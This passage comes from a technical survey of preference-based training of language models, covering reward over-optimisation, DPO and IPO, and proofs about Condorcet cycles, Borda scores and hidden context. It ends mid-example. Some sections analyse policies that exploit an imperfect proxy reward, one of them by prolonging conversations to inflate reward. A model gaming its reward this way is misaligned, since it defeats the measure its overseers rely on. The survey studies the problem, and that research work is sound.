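Stiennon and colleagues also tested how much a policy can train against a reward model before the reward stops being useful. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the predicted quality kept rising, but labellers preferred the summaries less often, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgements.

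Repeating this test at scale would take enormous numbers of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, a second reward model (the proxy) learns from those labels, and a policy trains against the proxy. The researchers can then track the gold reward, which in this setting is the true one.

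They found that the gold reward first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning is

gold reward = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With invented values of a = 3 and b = 1, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 when the KL divergence is about 55. It is back to zero at a divergence of about 400, although the proxy's score may look better than ever.

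Larger policies gained less from this training than smaller ones but over-optimised by about the same amount. In that experiment, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, which a trainer might also achieve by stopping earlier.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the trainer allows, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

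√min(log M, K)

Each term is a separate limit. A policy allowed to move by K can concentrate on about one output in e^K. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and a trainer who knows nothing about the rest cannot do better than the best of the compared outputs. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of n outputs exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, which explains the square root and the logarithm.

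Data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the possible gain by only about 25%. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the theory behind it assumes that the rewards of different outputs are independent, while a real reward model is useful because it generalises from one output to similar ones. The close fit therefore supports the formula as a summary of these experiments more than it supports the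 theory.

All the labels in both synthetic studies came from a gold reward, sometimes with Bradley–Terry noise added. A single reward therefore defined the true preferences, as it did for the simulated readers in the translation experiments, and the studies could measure only the harm from estimating that reward imperfectly.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

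r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input. The term with Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, and with it goes the sum that nobody could compute. What is left is a loss that depends only on the policy being trained and the reference policy:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

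Suppose the reference policy gives "The train is late" a probability of 0.2 and "The train has delay" a probability of 0.4, a judge prefers the first, and β is 0.5. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero, the implied preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69.

Suppose training moves both probabilities to 0.3. The winner's probability is now 1.5 times what it was and the loser's is 0.75 times, so their ratio has doubled. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × log 2, or 0.35, which corresponds to a 59% preference for the winner and a loss of 0.53. This pair's weight in the next update drops from 0.50 to 0.41. In practice, a simpler version without this weighting caused the language model to degenerate.

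Both probabilities could instead have fallen to 0.1. The ratio would again have doubled and the loss would be the same, but the preferred translation would be half as likely as before. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises DPO for controlling the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference policy.

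DPO is still a reward-based method, because its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], a single number for each output, as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every Bradley–Terry reward has an equivalent in this form, so DPO can represent the same preferences as an explicit reward model and no others. For any three outputs A, B and C, the differences in reward from A to B, B to C and C to A sum to zero, so DPO cannot represent a cycle of preferences either.

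*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) extends the equivalence to preferences that Bradley–Terry does not describe. As long as a finite best-fitting reward exists, DPO and the two-stage procedure have the same best policy, so they make the same compromise in fitting those preferences.

DPO and PPO can still produce different results in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on the Reddit task, it preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In direct comparisons, people chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 did so 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it did not, so changing the prompt could reverse the result. The trained models had at most 6 billion parameters.

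DPO normally learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO scores fresh outputs from the current policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a theoretical result that fixed-data methods need pairs covering everything any policy might produce, while data covering what the best policy produces is enough for PPO. The paper uses this to explain why PPO has done better in some experiments where the preference data was not diverse.

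Over-optimisation affects DPO too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward. Correcting for output length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Unanimous judgements and IPO

In the example of the ten judges, two dissenters kept the reward gap at 1.39. If nine of the ten had agreed, the gap would have been 2.20, and with 99 out of 100 it would have been 4.60. When the judges are unanimous, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it. The best policy multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap drives the losing output's probability to zero whatever β is, and the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

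Preference data usually looks unanimous, though true unanimity may be rare. Most pairs have only one judgement, which cannot show disagreement. Even with three randomly chosen judges, all three will choose A about half the time if 80% of people prefer it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage procedure often avoids this problem unintentionally. Trainers regularise the reward model and don't fit it perfectly, so the differences between its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Trainers can stop DPO early, but then the stopping time determines how far the policy moves from the reference model, which β was meant to control.

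The problem comes from the log-odds that Bradley–Terry uses as its scale. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, so the policy has far more to gain from the second improvement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the win probability itself, minus the KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts for something. For recorded pairs their loss is

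loss = (log [π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] − log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the part of β. The loss sets a target: the log-odds of winner over loser should rise by 1/(2τ) from their starting value, and going beyond the target costs as much as falling short. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1. The reference odds of "The train is late" over "The train has delay" were 0.2 to 0.4, or 0.5, and the target raises them to 1.36. Trained on the same judgement, DPO would have no stopping point.

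In the paper's simplest example, a policy starts with two equally likely outputs, and everyone prefers the first. DPO raises the first output's probability to 100%, whatever the penalty. IPO raises it to σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99% for τ = 0.1, 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10. The experiments behind IPO used only three or four possible outputs and no language model, so they confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence of how much the problem matters in large systems.

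*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target can be too small to correct a strong bias in the reference policy. If the starting probabilities are 0.1 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, reaching the target of 1 raises the winner's odds against the loser to only 0.68, so the policy still favours the worse output. This is a poor result if the judgement was right, though it may be acceptable if one hasty judgement shouldn't overturn what the model learned before.

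Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give a different argument for a target. They prove that without a required margin between winner and loser, neither the DPO loss nor the usual reward-model loss can guarantee a correct ranking. Their counterexample is a single pair whose scores the network can barely separate. A model that scores both outputs equally then has nearly the lowest possible loss, even though the tie counts as a ranking error. This worst-case result does not show that DPO usually fails.

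Mohri and Zhong also argue that the margin should depend on how much two outputs differ in meaning. A uniform margin would force a model to separate "The train is late" from "The train is delayed", even though they mean the same thing. Their version of DPO with adaptive margins won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of output quality.

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but still gives each output a single number. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that their objective is ordinary reward maximisation in which an output's reward is its average probability of beating outputs from a comparison policy. This average, called a Borda score, is finite and exists for any set of preferences, including cyclic ones, but it depends on which outputs the comparison policy produces.

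### One number for many tokens

A common criticism of this kind of training is that one score for a whole output gives little information about which tokens deserved it. Suppose a 40-token summary is excellent except for one wrong name, and the reward model scores it 1 point below average. With GRPO, all 40 tokens get the same negative advantage, so the policy becomes less likely to write the accurate phrases as well as the wrong name.

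In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed sequence-to-sequence reward modelling, in which the reward model produces text instead of a number. Comparing that text with the policy's output can show which tokens to encourage or discourage.

Defenders of scoring a summary with a single number can reply that the update is correct on average. An accurate phrase will also appear in summaries without the wrong name, where its advantage is positive, while the wrong name will keep appearing in summaries with low scores. The errors therefore cancel, though this may take many samples.

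PPO's value function can speed this up. If it predicts a final score of 0.8 after 20 tokens and −0.2 once the wrong name appears, the drop shows which token caused it. This works only if the value function has learned to recognise the mistake. The reward it learns from scores the whole output, but can still be sensitive to small details. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

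The criticism is therefore mainly about how efficiently a model learns, which may matter a great deal for long outputs. It is not evidence that a single reward can't represent preferences. Rewards for individual tokens add up to one number for the whole output, and DPO's implicit reward already has this form, since its log-ratio is a sum over tokens.

### Reward or regret

Knox and colleagues question what the fitted number means in tasks with several steps, where judges compare short stretches of behaviour. The standard model assumes that people prefer the stretch with more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one that falls least short of the best that was possible.

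For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a broken printer. Reply A asks for the model number, which earns 0 points but makes later help worth 5 points possible. Reply B offers a generic fix that earns 1 point immediately, but the best possible help after that earns only 2 more. B has the higher immediate reward, but A is better when judged by regret because it can lead to a total of 5 points, compared with 3 for B.

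Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to judgements of the second kind recovers numbers like 0 for A and −2 for B. These are advantages, which already take the future into account, so the right choice at each turn is the reply with the highest number. A trainer who mistakes them for rewards will add them up over the conversation instead.

Mistaking advantages for rewards is often harmless. If the best reply at every turn has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, always picking the best reply still gives the highest total. But comparisons determine advantages only up to an added constant. If the fit produces 1 and −1 instead of 0 and −2, every extra good turn adds a point, and the policy can raise its total by prolonging the conversation. Knox and colleagues concluded in 2023 that treating advantages as rewards does little damage once trainers deal with a particular pitfall, although they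 considered using the advantages directly simpler and better.

When a model gives a single answer to a single question, a judge who goes by regret makes the same choices as one who goes by reward. The regret of an answer is the reward of the best possible answer minus its own reward. The best possible answer is the same for both outputs in a pair, so the difference in regret is the difference in reward with its sign reversed. Summarisation and most of the translation experiments involve single answers, so the criticism matters mainly for long conversations and for models that carry out tasks in many steps.

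## Proofs about which preferences a single reward can represent

A single reward cannot represent some patterns of preference, and mathematicians can prove exactly which ones. These proofs cannot show how often such patterns occur among real judges. They also rest on assumptions, which in one prominent case undermine the conclusion.

### A cycle from three consistent raters

Suppose three raters rank three summaries from best to worst:

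- Rater 1: A, B, C
- Rater 2: B, C, A
- Rater 3: C, A, B

Suppose three raters compare summaries A, B and C. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each summary beats the next with probability 2/3, so the majority's choices form a cycle even though every rater is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A reward that matched the majority's choices would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

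A trainer can fit a Bradley–Terry reward anyway, but the result depends on which pairs the raters compare. Munos and colleagues prove that if both outputs in each pair are independent samples from the same distribution, the best-fitting reward reproduces each output's average win rate against that distribution. This holds because the slope of the training objective with respect to an output's reward is proportional to the gap between that output's actual and predicted average win rates, and every slope is zero at the best fit.

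If the trainer samples all three summaries equally often, each has an average win rate of 1/2, so the best fit gives them equal rewards. It then predicts 50% for every pair, although the true probability is 67%. This error would be hard to detect from the training loss, which averages 0.69 per comparison with equal rewards and would fall only to 0.64 if a model predicted every true probability.

Now suppose the raters compare only A with B and B with C. A Bradley–Terry reward fits both results exactly, with a gap of log 2 (about 0.69) for each pair. The gap between A and C is then log 4, so the reward predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. A actually beats C 33% of the time, but nothing in the training data contradicts the prediction.

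The choice of samples can determine which summary gets the highest reward. If the trainer samples A twice as often as B or C, the average win rates are 54% for C, 50% for A and 46% for B. C comes first because it is often compared with A, which it usually beats. A policy trained on this reward would write more summaries like C, and new comparisons would then favour B, which usually beats C. Repeated rounds of training could go around the cycle without settling.

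### Three levels of consistency

Preferences without cycles can still be hard for a reward to represent. The table lists three conditions, from least to most strict, for outputs A, B and C where A usually beats B and B usually beats C.

| Condition | What it requires | P(A beats C) if the other two probabilities are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No majority cycle | A usually beats C | Above 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C | At least 90% |
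| Bradley–Terry | The odds of A over C are the product of the other two odds | Exactly 98.8% |

Suppose that A beats C only 60% of the time. There is no cycle, and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C rank the outputs in the majority's order. But 60% is too low to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and much too low to fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Replacing the logistic function with another formula would not help if the new formula also computes a win probability from two rewards and never raises an output's chances when its opponent's reward goes up. B has a higher reward than C, so A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, which rules out 90%, 90% and 60%.

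Judges with consistent rankings cannot produce those figures either. If 10% of them prefer B to A and 10% prefer C to B, at most 20% can rank C above A, so A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A figure of 60% is possible only if some judges' own choices are cyclic or change from one comparison to the next. Judges with consistent rankings can still produce milder violations, even with the same three rankings that produced the cycle, if the proportions are different. If 80% of judges rank the outputs ABC, 10% BCA and 10% CAB, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time.

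Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. Under this condition, if A usually beats B, A also does at least as well as B against every other output. A therefore has a higher average win rate than B whichever outputs the trainer samples. Because the fit reproduces these averages, it gives A the higher reward. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward only has to rank outputs correctly, which is a good defence of Bradley–Terry when this condition holds.

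Without strong stochastic transitivity, the fitted reward can rank the wrong output first even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five labellers, two of whom rank the outputs ABC and three CAB. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, and everyone prefers A to B, so the majority's order is C, A, B. But if all pairs are compared equally often, A wins 70% of its comparisons and C only 60%, so the fitted reward ranks A first. It predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. A policy that maximised this reward without a KL penalty would always produce A, although three of the five labellers prefer C.

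### The theorem on Condorcet cycles

Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures a set of preferences if it reproduces the majority's order, meaning that r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. They prove that when there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority's choices contain no Condorcet cycle.

The three raters illustrate why a cycle makes a reward impossible. When there are no cycles, a reward always exists. To construct it, we add outputs to a list one at a time, placing each just before the first output it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Every output on the list then beats the one directly after it. If a later output also beat an earlier one, those two and the outputs between them would form a cycle. Since there are no cycles, every output beats all those after it, and numbering the list from the bottom up gives the reward.

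Any cycle implies a cycle of three outputs. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If B beats D, A, B and D form a cycle. If D beats B, B, C and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle, so a researcher looking for cycles needs to check only groups of three.

The positive half of the theorem resembles a standard result about individual choice. Zeng and colleagues explain that a reward can model one person's preferences if those preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the preferences of a majority.

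Their definition requires very little of a reward, so the negative half of the theorem is strong. If a cycle exists, no reward can reproduce the majority's choices, whatever formula connects rewards to probabilities. The positive half is weaker because it guarantees only that some reward orders the outputs correctly. That reward may imply the wrong probabilities, and Bradley–Terry training may not find it. For the five labellers, rewards of 3 for C, 2 for A and 1 for B would match the majority's choices, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first.

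### Are cycles almost certain?

Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles become nearly inevitable as the number of outputs grows. They begin with labellers who each pick a ranking uniformly at random. Three labellers ranking three outputs can give 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18.

We can divide n outputs into groups of three. The rankings within different groups are independent, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). With 30 outputs, the probability of a cycle is at least 43%, and with 300 it is over 99%. The true probabilities are higher, because 30 outputs form 4,060 triples and this calculation uses only ten of them.

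Real labellers do not rank at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which gives every output a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later choice from the remaining outputs in the same way. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7 and B then comes second with probability 2/3, so the ranking ABC has a probability of 8/21, or about 38%.

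If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast as outputs are added. For m labellers, where m is 3 or at least 5, the proof gives

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − exp(−(n − 2) / [3 · (6ρ²)^m])

where ρ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. With three labellers and ρ = 2, this formula guarantees a 95% chance of a cycle only once there are about 124,000 outputs. With five labellers it takes 72 million. With three labellers and ρ = 10 it takes 1.9 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and cycles would normally appear much sooner, but the words "almost certain" can refer to a very large set of outputs.

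The result depends heavily on the panel being small. In the Luce model, the probability that a labeller prefers one output to another is the first output's weight divided by the sum of the two outputs' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A single reward therefore fits the population perfectly, and the cycles appear only because a small panel is an imperfect sample of the population.

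When outputs A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the majority votes of three labellers form a cycle 2.5% of the time. As more labellers vote, the share preferring A to B and the share preferring B to C both approach about 67%, the share preferring A to C approaches about 80%, and the chance of a cycle falls toward zero. When all rankings are equally likely, cycles still occur in larger panels, but the majorities become very small. With 1,001 labellers, a typical majority is only about 51%, so treating the outputs as equally good loses very little.

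Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully align language models with human preferences. This follows if the goal is to reproduce the majority votes of a small panel, but trainers usually want to please a much larger population. If that population's preferences follow the Luce model, a reward works perfectly, and a preference model that reproduced the cycles in the panel's votes would be fitting noise.

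A cycle in the whole population requires lasting disagreement, such as three large groups that each hold the ranking of one of the three raters. Liu and colleagues also tried dividing a population at random among the six possible rankings of three outputs, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. There is no particular reason to expect real opinions to divide at random, so the frequency of cycles has to be measured, which a later section covers.

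The proof also assumes that labellers draw their rankings independently and that how they rank one group of outputs is unrelated to how they rank another. Shared standards can rule out cycles. Suppose an odd number of labellers each have an ideal length for a summary and always prefer whichever of two summaries is closer to it. For any pair, the labeller with the median ideal length sides with the majority, so the majority's order matches that labeller's. Adding more summaries therefore never creates a cycle, however much the labellers disagree about length. Real labellers care about several qualities, so they fall somewhere between this example and the Luce model.

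**Many outputs of similar quality.** A language model can produce a huge number of outputs, but most are gibberish that almost everyone ranks below a sensible answer. Including them makes the ratio ρ very large. A limit on ρ is more plausible for a few dozen good answers, but then n is small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few responses.

### Cycles below the best output

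A cycle may involve only outputs that a well-trained policy would avoid. In another example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A 54% of the time. A fourth output, D, beats each of the others between 51% and 53% of the time. No reward can match all of these preferences, but a trainer who wants the best output only needs a reward that ranks D first. In this example, a Bradley–Terry model fit to data where every pair appears equally often ranks D first, because D has the highest average win rate.

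Liu and colleagues prove that any set of outputs without ties divides into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is either a single output or a group whose members form a cycle, and every output in a higher tier beats every output in a lower one. A reward can always rank the tiers correctly. If the top tier has only one output, that output is the Condorcet winner, and a reward can identify it even if lower tiers contain cycles.

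If the top tier is a cycle, every choice loses to some other choice. In the opening example, a policy that always produces summary A loses to C two-thirds of the time. A later section explains when mixing several outputs helps with this problem.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how often a Condorcet winner exists. Under the Luce model with bounded weights, the probability falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

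where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of labellers, rounded up. For three labellers this is 1/√n, so increasing the number of outputs from 100 to 10,000 makes a winner about ten times less likely. The probability of avoiding cycles altogether falls much faster. A panel can therefore have a reasonable chance of agreeing on a winner even when a cycle is almost certain to exist somewhere.

The calculation still holds if a sufficiently small minority of the labellers have arbitrary rankings. Liu and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that with enough outputs the top tier will usually contain all of them, which would make the tiers of little help to defenders of rewards.

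But these results again concern small panels. In the population, the output with the largest weight is preferred to every other output more than half the time, however many outputs there are. The panel has no winner because it has too few votes to distinguish that output from others with similar weights.

### When the highest reward loses

Maximising a reward can conflict with winning comparisons even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, if something keeps the policy from always producing the best output. Munos and colleagues demonstrate this with three outputs, A, B and C, whose rewards are log 9 (about 2.20), log 2 (about 0.69) and 0. The policy must produce C exactly twice as often as A.

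Producing A one-third of the time and C two-thirds of the time gives the highest average reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always producing B. Yet always producing B wins 50.5% of comparisons against this mixed policy. B loses to A 82% of the time, but it beats C two-thirds of the time and is compared with C twice as often.

The two objectives conflict because average reward keeps rising as a gap widens, while a win probability can never exceed 1.

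A fixed ratio between two outputs is artificial, but a KL penalty can have a similar effect. The table gives an example with the rewards from the first section and invented starting probabilities. It shows two trained policies, each with a KL divergence of 0.12 from the reference policy. One maximises average reward at that divergence, and the other maximises win rate against the reference policy.

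| Output | Reward | Reference policy | Maximum reward | Maximum win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| B | 0 | 49% | 55% | 70% |
| C | −2 | 50% | 37% | 27% |

Maximising the reward makes the rare output A eight times as likely, while maximising the win rate mostly replaces C with B. The reward-maximising policy has the higher average reward (0.08 compared with −0.21) but loses 52% of direct comparisons with the policy that maximises the win rate.

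Munos and colleagues overstate this kind of conflict when they describe it as a disagreement with any reasonable notion of preference optimisation. A reward gap of 10 means that judges almost always choose A over B, but comparisons alone cannot show how much better A is. Nearly everyone might prefer A when it only corrects a spelling mistake in B, and then the win rate is the more sensible objective. But if A avoids dangerous medical advice, producing it more often could be worth losing some ordinary comparisons.

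Win rates have a problem of their own, because they can form a cycle between policies even when the outputs fit a reward. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine outputs, numbered 1 to 9, and a judge who always prefers the higher number. Each of three policies chooses at random from three outputs:

- Policy P chooses from 2, 4 and 9.
- Policy Q chooses from 1, 6 and 8.
- Policy R chooses from 3, 5 and 7.

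P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each in five of the nine possible pairings. If the numbers are the rewards, all three policies have an average reward of 5. A cycle of wins among three language models is therefore not evidence that people's preferences between individual outputs are cyclic.

### Rewards for tokens and whole outputs

A reward can also fail to represent preferences that contain no cycle because of how a trainer constructs it. Suppose each part of a two-part news summary can be either a, which reports a train delay, or b, which gives the cause. Readers like "ab" and "ba" equally and prefer both to "aa" and "bb", which repeat the same information.

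Now suppose the reward is a sum of terms that each depend only on the current token, with each part counting as one token. If a is worth r(a) and b is worth r(b), then "ab" and "ba" both score r(a) + r(b). This is halfway between 2r(a) for "aa" and 2r(b) for "bb", so the mixed summaries cannot score higher than both repetitive ones.

Letting the reward for a token depend on its position does not solve the problem. With r₁ for the first position and r₂ for the second, the total for the two mixed summaries is

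[r₁(a) + r₂(b)] + [r₁(b) + r₂(a)]

The total for "aa" and "bb" contains the same four terms, so the two totals are equal. Therefore, "ab" and "ba" cannot both score higher than "aa" and "bb".

A reward on the whole sequence doesn't have this difficulty, since it can give 1 to "ab" and "ba" and 0 to the others. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) formalises text generation with the entire output as one action that receives one reward.

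Token rewards can also represent these preferences if they depend on earlier tokens. For example, if the only reward is 1 for a second token that differs from the first, "ab" and "ba" each total 1 and the repetitive summaries total 0. DPO's implicit reward can do the same, because a language model's probability for each token depends on all the tokens before it.

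## Proofs about what is lost when many people share one reward

A single reward can misrepresent a group even when the majority's choices contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the probability that each summary beats each of the others, and its Borda score, which here is the sum of those probabilities.

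| Summary | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest Borda score. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equally sampled pairs also ranks B first. The previous section's example of five labellers shows the same pattern with different letters.

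### Why the fitted order follows Borda scores

As the previous section explained, the best-fitting reward reproduces each output's average win rate. If it gives B a higher reward than A, it predicts that B does better than A against every opponent, so B's predicted average is higher. Since the predicted averages equal the true ones, B also has the higher true average win rate, which is its Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the rankings by reward and by Borda score always match when the pairs are sampled uniformly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO.

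B gets a higher reward than A only because C is in the data. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40% and get the higher reward. Adding a weak output to the comparisons can therefore change which of two good outputs a policy learns to produce.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an equivalent example about favourite colours and calls the result counterintuitive. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because B is nobody's last choice while A is the last choice of 40% of people. Whether B is better depends on how much people care, and the same comparisons are compatible with opposite answers:

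| | Value to the 60% (A, B, C) | Value to the 40% (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

No method that relies only on who prefers which summary can pick the better one in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this impossibility is general and holds even with unlimited comparisons.

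Borda scores also give judges a reason to lie. If all of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Slightly more than a third of them would be enough.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between people as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The judge's identity is hidden context if the data is anonymous. The labelling instruction is also hidden context if some judges looked for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

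The main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the value of an answer by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. Mentioning it adds 9.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons favour the answer that omits it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

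An output's Borda score is its percentile in each person's ordering of the outputs, averaged over everyone. The 50-point benefit therefore counts no more than a 1-point benefit that puts the answer in the same place. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be an advantage, because giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the fitted order matches the order of average values if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every output. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because mentioning the grant divides people much more than other content does.

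Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each output instead of one number. In one version, the network predicts a mean μ and a variance v, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model can fit the 60/40 example almost exactly. If B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.2, and A has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 100, A beats each of them about 60% of the time and B almost always beats C. The large spread is a warning that people disagree about A. But the mean of 26 isn't a measurement of A's average value, because the comparisons would be the same in both cases in the table above.

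Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They trained reward models without labeling which comparisons were which, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
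|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One number | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted rewards, which penalises answers that do well on one standard and badly on the other. Predicting a distribution did not help without this pessimistic scoring. The test compared the reward models' scores for prepared answers, and did not measure how a chatbot trained with those models would behave. It also used two labelling instructions that the researchers already knew about, and the difference between them may be easier to detect than differences in people's values.

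### Strength of preference

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction a training method can lose when it sees only comparisons. They assume that each person assigns every output a utility u between 0 and 1 and compares outputs by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(x beats y) = σ(s · (u(x) − u(y)))

A larger s means that people choose more decisively. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

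(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

This holds even with infinitely many people, provided there are many outputs. The limit is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.5 for s = 5.

An example with s = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of people give output A a utility of 1 and every other output 0, while the remaining 80% give A 0 and every other output 0.1. The first group almost always chooses A and the second chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons, as do the other outputs. The comparisons therefore make every output look equally good, although A's average utility is 0.20 and every other output's is 0.08.

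Equilibrium training, covered in a later section, achieves the lowest possible distortion. Reward-based training does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion never exceeds the square of the minimum, but when s is large it is at least about s, which is twice the minimum. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in s.

The exponential loss arises when the trainer compares outputs that the policy rarely produces. Suppose that s = 5 and people have these utilities:

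| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

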